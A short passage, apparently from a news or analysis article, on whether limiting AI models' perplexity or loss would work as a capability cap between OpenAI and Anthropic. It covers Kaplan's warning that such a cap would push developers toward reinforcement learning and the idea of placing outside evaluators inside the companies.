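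Kaplan's other objection is harder to address. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904 but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. The Rupture Brief attributes the gap to training after the stage that perplexity measures. Kaplan warns that limiting perplexity alone would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for high-scoring outputs, and that this "may be a more dangerous path".

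Any limit the two companies agreed to would bind them both, so each has an interest in how the industry measures it. OpenAI's essays mention no outside verifier, while Kaplan raises the possibility of placing outside evaluators inside the companies. Those evaluators could run every model on a text that no developer had seen. This would make the losses comparable, though GPT-4o and o1 would probably still look equally capable on that measure.
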